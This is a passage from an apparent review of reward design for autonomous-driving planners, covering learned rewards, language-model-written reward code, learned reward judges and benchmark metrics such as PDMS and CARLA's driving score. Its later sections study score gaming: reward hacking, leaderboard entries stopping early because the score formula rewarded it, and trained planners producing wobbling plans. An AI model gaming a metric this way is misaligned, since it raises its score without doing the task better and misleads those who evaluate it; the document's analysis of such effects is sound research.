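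*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) presents a way to improve the reward while the agent learns. The agent maximises the task's own reward plus a learned bonus (the intrinsic reward). After each policy update, the algorithm calculates how a small change in the bonus would have changed the updated policy, and how that would have changed the task's reward. Multiplying the two effects gives the direction in which to adjust the bonus. For example, if one more point for early braking would have moved a policy parameter by 0.05, and each unit of that parameter adds 2 to the task's return, the extra point would have added 0.1 to the return, so the algorithm raises the bonus for early braking.

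This method takes only one training run, but it estimates a bonus's effect over just the next update, so it can miss a bonus that helps only later. Zheng and colleagues added their bonus to standard learning algorithms for Atari games and simulated robots. Ren and colleagues later tested the method on tasks that gave the score only at the end of each episode, and it learned slowly. They attribute this to its need for new episodes from the current policy at each update.

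Evolutionary search needs no derivatives. In the simplest version, the designer chooses the terms of the reward, such as progress, comfort and collisions, and a program varies their weights. The program trains an agent for each set of weights, scores the agents on the metric, keeps the best sets and changes them slightly for the next round. This automates the trial and error that Knox and colleagues found in every team that described its design process. But it cannot add a term the designer left out, and every set of weights requires a training run.

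### Reward functions written as code

Researchers then used language models to extend the search from weights to whole programs. According to *R^2E* (2026), early systems such as L2R and Text2Reward depended on templates, worked examples and human feedback. *Eureka* (2023) automated the process. A language model writes several reward functions as code, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the code based on the results.

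*Eureka*'s rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on every simulated-robot task in Isaac and on 15 of the 20 object-handling tasks in Dexterity. After one round, they already outperformed L2R's rewards with the same number of attempts. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, performance fell but still reached the human level on most Isaac tasks. Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and some of the least similar performed much better than those. A reward can therefore train an agent well without resembling what an expert would write, as the optimal reward problem suggests.

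Later systems changed the search method. RF-Agent searches a tree of possible revisions, and *R^2E* assigns different roles to the language model because earlier systems used it to generate new samples without direction. Revolve applied the approach to driving. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that Revolve's rewards can contain conditions and time-dependent terms, and often have an unconventional but effective structure. It also warns that the search can select code that fits only the drives used to evaluate it.

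Testing a reward means training an agent, which takes much longer than the fraction of a second needed to test a program that sorts a list. *EvoNav* (2026), which searches for robot navigation rewards, therefore starts by screening candidates with simple rules on recorded trajectories.

*Eureka* needs a metric to choose between candidate rewards, and two systems from November 2025 try to work without being given one. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) creates the metric automatically along with the reward. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) aims for superhuman play in a racing game with no metric and only limited human feedback. Such systems are less useful when a benchmark already supplies the score, because their measure of success may disagree with it.

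### Expressiveness, cost and luck

| Method | Feedback it needs | What its reward can express | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | one score per episode | any score for a single episode, if the state holds the relevant history | one, plus a forecasting network |
| Randomised return decomposition | one score per episode | sums of per-step rewards | one, plus a reward network |
| Learned intrinsic reward | the task's own reward or score | a bonus that helps this agent learn | one, with a costlier update |
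| Search over weights or code | a score for each trained agent | whatever the chosen terms or code allow | one per candidate |

None of these methods gives a fixed reward that ranks policies as the DAI product does, because no such reward exists. Searching for a reward avoids this problem because the reward only has to produce a good final policy. Reward code can also keep running totals, so a language model given CARLA's formula could write the exact telescoping reward.

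The main obstacle to searching for a reward in driving is the number of training runs required. Testing 80 candidate rewards at the scale of Jaeger and colleagues' final CARLA agent would take 24 billion samples, about half the experience used in *DriveZero*. Shorter runs use fewer samples but may lead to the wrong choice of reward. In Jaeger and colleagues' small experiments, which reward worked best depended on the mini-batch size, so a search at the smaller size would have rejected the reward that worked better at the larger one.

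Luck can also make a reward look better than it is. Suppose 80 equally good rewards each get one run, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, as they did for Jaeger and colleagues' simple reward with the larger mini-batches. The top-scoring reward will then appear about 7 points better than it is. Retraining the leading candidates with new seeds, as Qian and colleagues did with their chosen settings, exposes such luck. A team that only wants one good driving agent can keep the top scorer if its score holds up on new drives, but that does not show that its reward was better.

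Methods that divide up a single run's score can credit or penalize the agent's actions for results that were due to chance. One score covers a thousand steps, and Ren and colleagues point out that many different rewards can fit the same scores. When CARLA lowers the score because another car hit the agent from behind, a fitted reward may penalize whatever the agent happened to be doing. Using more drives averages out these errors if such crashes are unrelated to the agent's behaviour. A preference for smooth rewards also reduces the effect of chance, but it weakens the penalties for real mistakes.

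## Driving models trained on a benchmark score or on a learned prediction of it

An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns camera images into a planned path. Because NAVSIM scores one four-second path per scene, a trainer can treat the path as one action and use its PDMS or EPDMS as the reward, without dividing the score among steps. The return then has one term, so discounting has no effect.

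### One plan as one action

In the example of the parked van, one path leaves the drivable area and has a PDMS of 0, one passes too close to a cyclist and has 0.48, and one leaves a wide gap and has 0.90. Suppose a planner currently chooses them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so its expected PDMS is 0.366. The network gives each path a number, and a standard function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The policy gradient changes each path's number in proportion to

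probability × (score − expected score)

This is −0.183 for leaving the road, +0.023 for the narrow gap and +0.160 for the wide one. Training therefore makes the model less likely to leave the road and much more likely to take the wide gap.

The benchmark computes the product inside PDMS before the learning algorithm receives the score, so the multiplication causes no difficulty here. The coin-flip argument against the DAI product doesn't apply either, because PDMS is a trajectory-level metric.

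ZTRS, a planner from Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, does this with 16,384 paths obtained by clustering recorded drives. The benchmark's rules can score every path in advance for each of the about 103,000 training scenes, giving 1.7 billion scores. Each update then uses the scores of all 16,384 paths, whereas ordinary policy-gradient methods try one path or a small group.

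With two random seeds, ZTRS reached EPDMS scores of 85.3 and 85.5, while REINFORCE, choosing from the same list of paths, reached 75.0 and 72.6. Both methods can use the exact score, so the gap of more than ten points comes from how efficiently they learn from it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a further weakness of group methods such as GRPO. In routine scenes, all the plans in a group may get nearly the same score. If eight plans all score 0.9, every advantage is zero and the planner learns nothing from that scene.

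ZTRS's reward also omits the filter that the benchmark's EPDMS uses to excuse a violation when the human driver broke the same rule, so a plan that has to use the oncoming lane to pass the van gets 0 in training.

The other difference concerns EC, the subscore for agreement between successive plans. It depends partly on the previous plan, so even this one-step problem needs a little memory. Li and colleagues subtract 0.2 from a path's reward if it conflicts with the path the planner preferred a moment earlier. This raised EC from 53.8% to 77.2% and EPDMS from 84.2 to 85.3.

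Training on the score did not beat imitation on every test. On the standard test set, the same kind of network trained to copy human drivers scored 86.2, slightly more than ZTRS. On navhard, a two-stage test with rarer and more dangerous scenes, ZTRS scored 45.5, while a comparable planner that had learned partly from human drives scored 41.7. ZTRS's results do not come from its policy alone, because it chooses its final path by combining the policy's probabilities with subscore predictions from separate outputs.

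### Changing the reward and keeping the metric

Li and colleagues trained ZTRS on parts of EPDMS to find out what each part contributes. *HAD* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards in a different planner. This planner first picks two rough paths, then makes 25 variants of each by stretching or shrinking it by up to 8% and rotating it by up to six degrees. A second network refines and ranks the variants. The table gives subscores and EPDMS in per cent.

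| Planner | Reward | No at-fault collision | Progress | Agreement of plans | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTRS | safety terms | 98.6 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| ZTRS | safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| ZTRS | safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |
| HAD | closeness to the human path | 92.0 | 88.7 | 3.9 | 62.6 |
| HAD | closeness and PDMS | 97.9 | 88.0 | 80.8 | 86.9 |
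| HAD | PDMS | 97.9 | 88.1 | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| HAD | one reward per subscore | 98.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 88.6 |

With safety terms alone, ZTRS drove cautiously and made little progress. Adding the progress term raised EPDMS by more than ten points with almost no increase in collisions. Adding comfort last raised it by another 2.9 points, mainly because successive plans agreed more closely. The subscore for that agreement rose by 27.4 points and has a weight of 2/16, so it added about 3.4 points, partly offset by small losses in other subscores.

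HAD scored 87.3 without any reinforcement learning. Using PDMS as the reward added half a point, while rewarding closeness to the human path lowered the score by almost 25 points. A path can stay near the human's on average and still swerve or jerk, and the planner trained on closeness met the limits on acceleration and jerk in only 41% of scenes. Combining the two rewards also gave a worse result than using PDMS alone.

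The best version of HAD trains on each subscore separately instead of on the product. It has one output per subscore, which assigns probabilities to the 25 variants of a path. For each subscore, the trainer standardises the variants' values within the group, as GRPO does. It rewards each output for assigning probability to variants that are better than average, and adds up these rewards with fixed weights. To rank its paths, HAD does use the logarithm of a product, which it computes by adding the logarithms of the outputs for the multipliers to the logarithm of a weighted average of the others.

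Separate rewards can help when a whole group of plans fails. If all 25 variants leave the drivable area, they all have a PDMS of zero, and the planner can't learn from PDMS which of them kept a safer distance from other cars, but the separate subscores still differ. Yao and colleagues make a related argument that a single number is too coarse and encourages reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward without driving better. Their gain over plain PDMS is 0.8 points, which is only weak support for separate rewards.

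HAD's reported lead over the best earlier planner, EvaDrive, is 2.3 points (88.6 against 86.3), but this lead is less certain than the comparison of rewards. Applying the EPDMS formula to the averaged subscores reverses the order, giving 87.7 for HAD and 88.3 for EvaDrive. Averaged subscores don't reproduce EPDMS exactly, but a reversal this large may mean that the two results come from different versions of the scoring code.

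### A route contains many plans

A drive of 200 seconds contains 50 four-second plans placed end to end. If each had an independent 2% chance of a crash, only 36% of drives would finish without one. (A real car replaces each plan long before the four seconds are over, so it can correct some mistakes in time.)

The best plan for the next four seconds can also take the car off its route. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fork where the car should move right to take the side road. A plan that continues straight may be safe, legal and smooth, so it gets a high PDMS even though the car misses its turning.

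Adding up the scores of successive plans brings back the problem with additive rewards. If the trainer rewards each of the 50 plans with its PDMS, a crash in one plan lowers the total by at most one point out of 50, or 2%, whereas hitting a vehicle lowers the score of an otherwise clean CARLA drive by 41%.

Some researchers train over sequences of plans. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) treats each plan as an action and trains a network to estimate the value of the plan and everything after it. It simulates plans the car did not choose, assuming that other road users don't react, but uses these simulations only to train the network on short-term outcomes. *CRAFT* (2026) scores alternative plans in simulated futures for progress and infractions, and adds a safety reward based on the action the car carries out in CARLA. Yang and colleagues list a driving score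 of 75.8 for it on Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA routes. Such methods need to estimate a plan's consequences beyond the four seconds it covers, which NAVSIM training leaves out.

Training on single plans carries over to longer drives to some extent. The HUGSIM simulator renders new camera images as the car moves, so mistakes can build up. Its score multiplies safety by comfort and time to collision at each moment, averages the product over the drive, and multiplies that average by route completion. HAD's camera-only version completed 47.5% of the route on average and scored 30.8. ZTRS completed about 42%, against 34.5% for the planner that learned partly from human drives. Li and colleagues give ZTRS's combined score as 28.9 in one place and 32.9 in another. Both ZTRS and the camera-only HAD scored above 85 on single plans, but neither completed half the route on average.

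### Why predict a score that a formula already gives

In HAD's training, simulating one path and computing its PDMS took 0.245 seconds. Yao and colleagues replaced this with a table of 8,192 scored paths for each scene and gave every new path the score of the nearest one. This took 0.0042 seconds per path and cut training from 64.4 hours to 13.6. But a small shift in position can change a multiplier from 1 to 0. A path that just touches the kerb should score zero, but it may get 0.9 if its nearest neighbour in the table stays on the road.

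To calculate PDMS, the simulator also needs the road boundaries and the positions of every nearby vehicle and pedestrian over the next four seconds. NAVSIM has these labels, but most recordings, such as ordinary dashcam videos, don't. A network that predicts the score from camera images could in principle turn such videos into training data.

Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) built a predictor of this kind in *IRL-VLA*, mainly to avoid running a simulator during training. Their reward world model takes a planned path and images from several cameras, extracts features of the scene along the path, and predicts each subscore with a separate small network. The labels come from NAVSIM's simulator. To include bad plans as well as good ones, the team scored unfinished paths from inside their planner, clusters of human paths, and plans from altered starting positions. They left out the subscore for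 agreement between successive plans because it requires two simulations per scene.

The model does less than its name suggests. Inverse reinforcement learning, the "IRL" in the title, usually means inferring a reward from human behavior, but this model learns from computed scores. It also doesn't predict how the scene will change, which *IRL-VLA* acknowledges as a limitation in its supplement.

The printed formula also adds the predicted subscores, whereas EPDMS multiplies some of them. With eight subscores and equal weights, a plan that leaves the road but is otherwise perfect would score 0.875 instead of zero. Jiang and colleagues say their weights follow EPDMS, but EPDMS has no weights for its multipliers, so the actual penalty is unclear.

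The planner first learned to imitate human drivers, then trained with PPO on the predicted reward. EPDMS on the first stage of navhard rose from 74.4 to 74.9. Progress rose from 83.9 to 96.2, while the collision subscore fell from 98.3 to 96.9 and the subscore for staying on the road fell from 92.4 to 91.3. A summed reward that penalizes violations too lightly could produce this pattern.

The half-point gain also depended on how heavily training weighted imitation. Jiang and colleagues tried three weights, and two of them led to scores of 73.9 and 73.4, below the planner's score before reinforcement learning. They did not train the same planner on the simulator's own scores, so nobody can tell how much the prediction errors reduced the gain.

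### A vision-language model as the judge

Chen and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi, made that comparison. Their reward model, DriveReward, is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. It has about a billion parameters, which is small for this type of model. It takes one front-camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, a navigation instruction such as "turn left", and the path to be scored. It writes out its reasoning and then gives the scores.

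DriveReward's training paths come from human drivers, a bank of recorded paths and existing planners, so they include collisions and departures from the road. NAVSIM's simulator supplies the five subscores of PDMS, and Chen and colleagues added two more. Command following is 1 if the path ends close enough laterally to the end of the human's path, and 0 otherwise. Legality is 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 for neither. A much larger vision-language model assigned the legality labels and wrote the explanations from which DriveReward learned to reason. The team drew the path and the points of collision on the larger model's images to help it, but DriveReward receives images without these marks.

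On 5,000 test samples, DriveReward was right about collisions 80.6% of the time and about leaving the drivable area 81.2% of the time. None of the general models tested, which had up to eight billion parameters, exceeded 65% on either. Without the written reasoning, DriveReward's accuracy fell to 71.3% and 73.6%. It reached 97.6% on legality, but this measures agreement with the larger model's labels, which may be wrong. Its predictions of progress were off by 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since progress has a weight of 5/12 in PDMS, an error of that size alone can shift a plan's score by almost 0.10.

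A judge that is wrong about one collision in five can still be useful for training. Suppose it labels a safe plan safe 80% of the time and a crashing plan safe 20% of the time. The safe plan's average reward is then 0.6 higher than the crashing plan's, where it would be 1 higher with a perfect judge. Over many scenes the planner still learns to avoid crashes, though more slowly. This works if the errors are unrelated to the kind of plan. If the judge regularly misses low kerbs, the planner can learn to drive over them.

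Chen and colleagues trained two planners on both the predicted and the computed PDMS, and a third on the predicted score only.

| Planner | PDMS before | After training on predicted PDMS | After training on computed PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 80.8 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 89.1 | 90.7 | not tested |

Training on the predicted score gave gains of 1.2 to 1.6 points. Where the two can be compared, this was just over half the gain from training on the computed score. Training on the computed score also lowered the smallest planner's collision subscore from 97.5 to 96.9, while raising its progress from 74.9 to 80.3. IRL-VLA's loss of safety may therefore have causes other than its additive formula.

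DriveReward was much less helpful for choosing between finished plans. When the planner AdaThinkDrive proposed four paths per scene, always taking the one with the highest computed PDMS would have raised the average from 90.3 to 93.0, but letting DriveReward choose raised it only to 90.5. Errors don't average out in a single choice, and four proposals from the same planner may differ too little for DriveReward to tell them apart.

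The team also trained a planner for Bench2Drive, where the car drives whole routes in the CARLA simulator. DriveReward had learned only from recordings of real streets, so Bench2Drive tested it on unfamiliar, computer-generated images.

| Reward in training | Driving score | Routes finished without an infraction |
|---|---|---|
| none (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% |
| predicted PDMS | 51.4 | 20.8% |
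| computed PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0% |
| computed PDMS with predicted command following and legality | 57.1 | 27.2% |

Training on the predicted score produced about three quarters of the improvement that training on the computed score did, although comfort fell sharply with both. The experiment also shows that a reward for short plans can considerably raise the driving score of a whole route, even though it isn't the driving score. The trained models still score far below the best planner in Yang and colleagues' survey, which scores almost 90 on the same benchmark.

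The last row suggests that a learned judge can be useful even where PDMS is available. PDMS does not account for red lights or missed turnings, so a model that detects them adds information to the reward. EPDMS has a term for traffic lights, but computing it requires their recorded state.

### Learning from crashes that did not happen in the recording

In *RELACS*, Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues trained a judge on CARLA instead of NAVSIM. Recordings of good driving contain few failures, so they created failures in the simulator. They had an expert program drive, and also produced versions in which the car received a different instruction, such as to go left, or did not brake. This gave them pairs of similar situations with different outcomes, which the simulator labeled.

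RELACS scores a video of the drive rather than a plan. One network compresses the video, and a second network predicts the infraction penalty, the distance covered, the value of the car's situation, and subtasks that identify events such as hitting a vehicle or leaving the road. The model combines these predictions into a single reward.

On CARLA test videos, the rank correlation between RELACS's predicted scores and the true scores was 0.80, where 1 means identical order. For two earlier rewards, Vista and VIPER, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.11. Both measure how well a video model can predict what happens next, and a crash can be just as predictable as ordinary driving. On YouTube videos, Vista's average score was 0.89 for expert driving and 0.87 for crashes, while RELACS's averages were 0.92 and 0.54. RELACS's correlation with the three labels (expert, near crash and crash) was 0.66.

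RELACS scores the worst drives too high. Videos with a true score below 0.2 received 0.37 on average, and near crashes on YouTube received 0.82. A planner trained on this reward would be penalized too little for its most serious mistakes. Çakar and colleagues don't report training a planner this way, so how well the ranking works as a reward is unknown.

### Copying the formula or correcting it

IRL-VLA and DriveReward mostly learn to imitate a formula that the researchers already had, and RELACS learns from quantities that CARLA can compute. LR4GPM and RUDDER aimed instead to find rewards for single steps that would guide an agent towards a score for a whole drive or a set of drives. Even a perfect copy of PDMS would still give one number for a four-second plan, and it would not solve the problem of longer routes. A copy is faster than the original formula and can score recordings without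 labels. DriveReward's results support using the computed score where it is available.

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, use a vision-language model for something the formula can't do. DriveJudge computes seven subscores with exact rules, and the model only decides which of the rules apply in the scene. Its score is

(sum of g × w × s) / (sum of g × w)

where s is a subscore, w its weight and g the model's judgement of whether the rule applies, from 0 to 1. If the car has to cross into the oncoming lane to get round roadworks, the model can set g to zero for lane keeping and driving direction. In one such scene, EPDMS heavily penalised the car and DriveJudge gave it full marks.

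To label their training data, Sun and colleagues found moments when human drivers scored badly under the rules and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. This produced 33,577 two-second clips, of which 15.3% showed real failures. If the annotators approved of a drive that broke a rule, the team labelled that rule as not applicable. They then trained the model further on pairs of paths, rewarding it for giving the higher score to the path that people preferred.

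| Test | EPDMS | DriveJudge | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a reasonable drive scores above an unreasonable one | 57.7% | 78.9% | 50% |
| Agreement with people's preference between two paths | 56.5% | 82.8% | 50% |

The first test disadvantages EPDMS because its clips come from scenes chosen because human driving scored low under the rules. Exact rules still helped. The smaller version of the model, with two billion parameters, reached 78.0% on the first test when it chose among computed rules, but 68.7% when it had to give a score directly after similar training. But DriveJudge still needs the positions of other vehicles and a map of the lanes, so unlike DriveReward, it can't score unlabelled video.

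On ordinary scenes, the correction hardly changes how planners rank. Sun and colleagues scored eight planners on navtest with both EPDMS and DriveJudge. DriveJudge gave all eight higher scores, but only one pair swapped places, and those two were within 0.6 points of each other on EPDMS.

Nobody has yet used DriveJudge as a reward, though Sun and colleagues suggest doing so as a next step. Its formula would need to change first, because it has no multipliers. If all seven rules apply and have equal weights, a plan that causes a collision but passes every other check scores 6/7, or about 0.86, while its EPDMS score is zero.

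## What happens to driving when the score becomes the target

In 2024, two leading teams on the CARLA Leaderboard programmed their cars to stop long before the end of the route, because stopping gave a higher driving score than finishing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Both cars had learned to drive by imitation, so a badly designed reward was not the cause. An agent trained on a reward that exactly matched the driving score used then would have had the same incentive to stop.

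### Why stopping early paid

Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor (0.60 for hitting a vehicle). Suppose a car commits infractions at a steady rate. After it has covered a fraction x of the route, its score is about

100 · x · e^(−kx)

where k measures how much the infractions of a whole route would shrink the score. The slope of this curve is 100 · e^(−kx) · (1 − kx), so the score rises until x = 1/k and then falls. If k is below 1, the peak lies beyond the end of the route and the car should finish. If k is above 1, the car should stop at 1/k. Each expected collision with a vehicle adds ln(1/0.60) = 0.51 to k, so two collisions per route are enough to make stopping pay, though only just before the end.

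Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, calculated where their own car should stop to maximise its score. Their entry came second in the camera-and-sensor track of that year's CARLA challenge. On the official test routes, which average 10.3 km, stopping early raises the score of any car whose infractions multiply its score by less than 0.907 per kilometre. Their car's factor was 0.43, which gives k = 8.7 and a best stopping point of 1.18 km. They chose 1.5 km because the test town seemed to have fewer dangerous situations than the town where they had measured the factor. At that distance the car set its target speed to zero and waited 180 seconds for the simulator to end the run.

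Zimmerlin (2024), in *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, reports results with and without early stopping on 20 long validation routes. Without early stopping, the car completed 70.1% of the route on average and scored 0.70. When it stopped after one kilometre, it completed 8.0% and scored 4.81. The steady-rate formula predicts a score below 0.70 without early stopping. The actual score is probably higher because real infractions cluster and a few routes with few infractions raise the average.

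The entry with the highest score, 6.9, also stopped early deliberately. According to *CarLLaVA* (2024), the car tracked its distance and stopped only when its steering was nearly straight, to avoid standing in a junction where others might hit it. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that every good entry must have stopped early, explicitly or implicitly, since none completed more than 18.1% of the route. That is less certain, because a car that gets stuck also completes little of its route.

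Route length matters as much as the formula. *SimLingo* (2025) notes that Bench2Drive's routes are only about 150 metres long. On a route that short, a car with a factor of 0.43 per kilometre has a k of 0.13, so it should always finish to maximise its score.

### The formula that CARLA adopted in 2025

CARLA explained that participants had "figured out over time" that completing the route was not the best way to a high score. It attributed this to the exponential form of the penalty and wrote that such strategies "go against the spirit of the leaderboard". Since March 2025, the infraction coefficients add up in the denominator instead. At a steady rate, the score is about

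100 · x / (1 + mx)

where m is the sum of the coefficients expected over the whole route. The slope is 100 / (1 + mx)², which is always positive, so driving on always raises the score. The table compares the two formulas for a car with k = 8.7, assuming that all its infractions are collisions with vehicles. That means 17 collisions per route and m = 17 × 0.70 = 11.9.

| Share of the route driven | Old formula | Formula since March 2025 |
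|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 7.7 |

The second half of the route now adds half a point, so even a car this bad has an incentive to finish, though a weak one.

The new formula still leaves some incentive to stop. The steady-rate calculation assumes that a car decides in advance how far to drive, but a car that keeps track of its own infractions could do better. If the same car completes the first 20% of its route without a collision, it has 20 points. If it then drives on at its usual rate, it will hit about 14 more vehicles and finish with around 9.5 points, so stopping at 20% would roughly double its score. The effect is much smaller for a good driver. A car with a clean record and 90% of the route behind it should stop only if the chance of hitting a vehicle in the last tenth is above 24%.

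Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, in which the penalty depends on infractions per kilometre instead of the number of infractions. The score then grows in proportion to the distance driven. In Zimmerlin's test, which used harsher penalty factors to keep the scores in a similar range, the car scored 5.0 when it drove on and 1.0 when it stopped after a kilometre.

### Wrong-way plans and wobbling plans

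Early stopping is easy to spot because the car stands still. Zhu and colleagues looked for less visible effects in NAVSIM by comparing released planners before and after optimisation, using both the score and separate measurements of how the planners drove.

They first constructed plans that should have the same PDMS even though some were obviously worse. They took plans that followed the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing the speed, so that some ran against the traffic. They kept 42 pairs, from 37 scenes, in which both plans avoided collisions, stayed on the drivable area and made nearly the same progress. The wrong-way plans drove against the traffic for an average of 8.8 metres, yet the average PDMS of the two groups differed by only 0.00002. If driving direction had been a multiplier, as it is in EPDMS, the wrong-way plans would have scored 0.80 lower.

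These pairs show what PDMS permits, but the trained planners made only slight use of it. ReCogDrive-2B, a planner with a two-billion-parameter vision-language model, learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on PDMS. The second stage raised its PDMS from 0.863 to 0.905 and lowered its average subscore for driving direction from 0.980 to 0.967.

The same training had a much larger effect on the shape of the plans. A NAVSIM plan has eight points half a second apart. Zhu and colleagues measured heading jitter by adding up how much the turn from one segment to the next changes along the plan, so jitter is almost zero for a steady curve and high for a path that wobbles left and right. ReCogDrive-2B's average jitter rose from 0.50 to 1.69 radians (29 to 97 degrees).

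PDMS hardly responds to this jitter because it scores the simulated car's movement rather than the plan itself. A controller steers the car along the planned points, and the car's simulated motion smooths out much of the jitter. After training, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Comfort is also a pass-or-fail check with generous limits, so a planner that already passes gains almost nothing from a smoother plan. Only 0.14% of all the plans tested failed the check. To test this explanation, Zhu and colleagues smoothed the plans of another trained planner, DiffusionDriveV2, which removed 70% to 74% of the jitter but changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01.

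Passengers may never notice wobbling plans if a real car's controller smooths them too, and Zhu and colleagues accept that a planner and a controller may work well together. Similar caution applies to a result from the nuPlan simulator, where reinforcement learning raised a planner's score by 0.034 in replayed traffic and its average peak forward jerk from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³, still far below the comfort limit of about 4.

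### The planner that improved almost everywhere

NoRD, another planner trained on PDMS, shows that these side effects are avoidable. Its PDMS rose from 0.738 to 0.846, its jitter fell from 0.99 to 0.78 radians, and its subscores for direction and lane keeping improved. Only the distance between the plan and the car's simulated path stayed about the same.

NoRD chooses from a fixed list of path shapes derived from human driving, so training can't introduce new wobbles. It also started from a low score, which left more real mistakes to correct. Zhu and colleagues mentioned both explanations but tested neither.

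The PDMS progress subscore rose by 0.09 after training, although the planner drove slightly more slowly. The increase came mostly from safer driving, because PDMS records zero progress for any plan that crashes or leaves the road, and the share of plans without such a failure rose from 82% to 92%. Among those plans, progress barely changed.

Searching for a high-scoring plan while driving can have the same side effects as training for a high score. TOAD leaves a planner's network unchanged and searches for a plan with a higher predicted PDMS. On difficult scenes, one round of search found plans whose true PDMS was 0.008 higher on average, but their direction subscore fell from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD does not simply use the plan with the highest predicted PDMS, and the plans it chose kept to the right direction more often. When the objective included driving direction, the direction subscore rose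 slightly.

### Gains that depend on how the car follows the plan

A planner that wobbles is unlikely to fail within a single four-second plan, so Zhu and colleagues ran five planners in a simulator that produces new camera images as the car moves. The planners replanned every half second for four seconds, in 288 scenes chosen because an earlier planner had failed in them.

They ran every scene in two ways. In one, a controller followed the plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car to the plan's exact position for half a second later and took its speed from the plan. Everything else, including the first plan, stayed the same.

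| Planner | PDMS on single plans | Heading jitter | Closed-loop change with a controller | Closed-loop change with playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.50 → 1.69 | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.64 → 1.56 | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.48 → 0.55 | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.99 → 0.78 | +0.186 | +0.156 |
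| TOAD (search only) | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.39 → 0.25 | +0.073 | +0.093 |

For three of the five planners, optimisation improved driving with a controller and made it much worse with playback. With playback, Qwen-Drive left the road in 26 scenes before reinforcement learning and in 111 after it. With a controller, the number fell from 66 to 27.

The reversal seems to require repeated planning. When Zhu and colleagues made Qwen-Drive keep its first plan for all four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed the trained planner's score by only 0.005. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of its plans included slowing down between half a second and one second ahead, but the next plan usually set a higher speed for the same moment, by 2.2 m/s on average. In one scene, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

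Qwen-Drive's jitter hardly changed in training, so jitter alone cannot explain the reversals. The reversals may occur because the controller hides variations in the plan that playback passes on to the next round of planning, but Zhu and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

A real car has a controller and cannot jump to a planned position, so the runs with a controller are more realistic in this respect. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the trained planners would do worse on a road. It does show that their gains depend on the controller as well as the planner, so a carmaker that installs such a planner with a different controller would have to test it again.

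### Two opposite results on EPDMS

EPDMS includes several things that PDMS leaves out, so it can partly check planners trained with PDMS. Zhu and colleagues found that ReCogDrive-2B's EPDMS rose by 1.9 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, after training with PDMS. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs ten families of driving models with common evaluation code, found that it fell by 5.1 points. Both studies used the released versions of the planner and the same test set, navtest.

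The main difference is extended comfort, the EPDMS subscore for agreement between successive plans. A planner fails it if the car's simulated motion under the two plans differs too much, for instance by more than 0.7 m/s² in acceleration. Fu and colleagues included this subscore, but Zhu and colleagues left it out because they used EPDMS to rescore single plans, and the subscore requires two.

Extended comfort has a weight of 2 out of 16. ReCogDrive-2B's extended comfort subscore fell 58.7 points, from 86.2 to 27.5, which lowers the total by about 7.3 points (58.7 × 2/16). Adding this back to the total's change of −5.1 gives +2.2, close to the other paper's +1.9. The same calculation works for the other planners.

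| Planner | EPDMS change, Fu and colleagues | Part due to extended comfort | Change without it | EPDMS change, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | −5.1 | −7.3 | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | −6.1 | −8.0 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Qwen-Drive | −3.8 | −5.5 | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| NoRD | +8.2 | −0.2 | +8.4 | +9.7 |

The estimates are rough because they ignore the multipliers in EPDMS, and Fu and colleagues trained their own version of ReCogDrive-8B. Still, the missing term explains why the signs differ for three planners and agree for NoRD.

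A smaller difference remains in lane keeping. ReCogDrive-2B's subscore fell by about six points in both papers, but it started at 97 in one and 86 in the other. The filter that excuses violations the human driver also committed probably explains this gap. *PriorEye* (2026) gives a formula in which the filter covers lane keeping as well as the multipliers. Human drivers often fail the lane-keeping check, so scoring without the filter would lower every planner's result. Different software could also contribute, since *The Constant Eye* (2026) reports using an official bug-fixed version of EPDMS.

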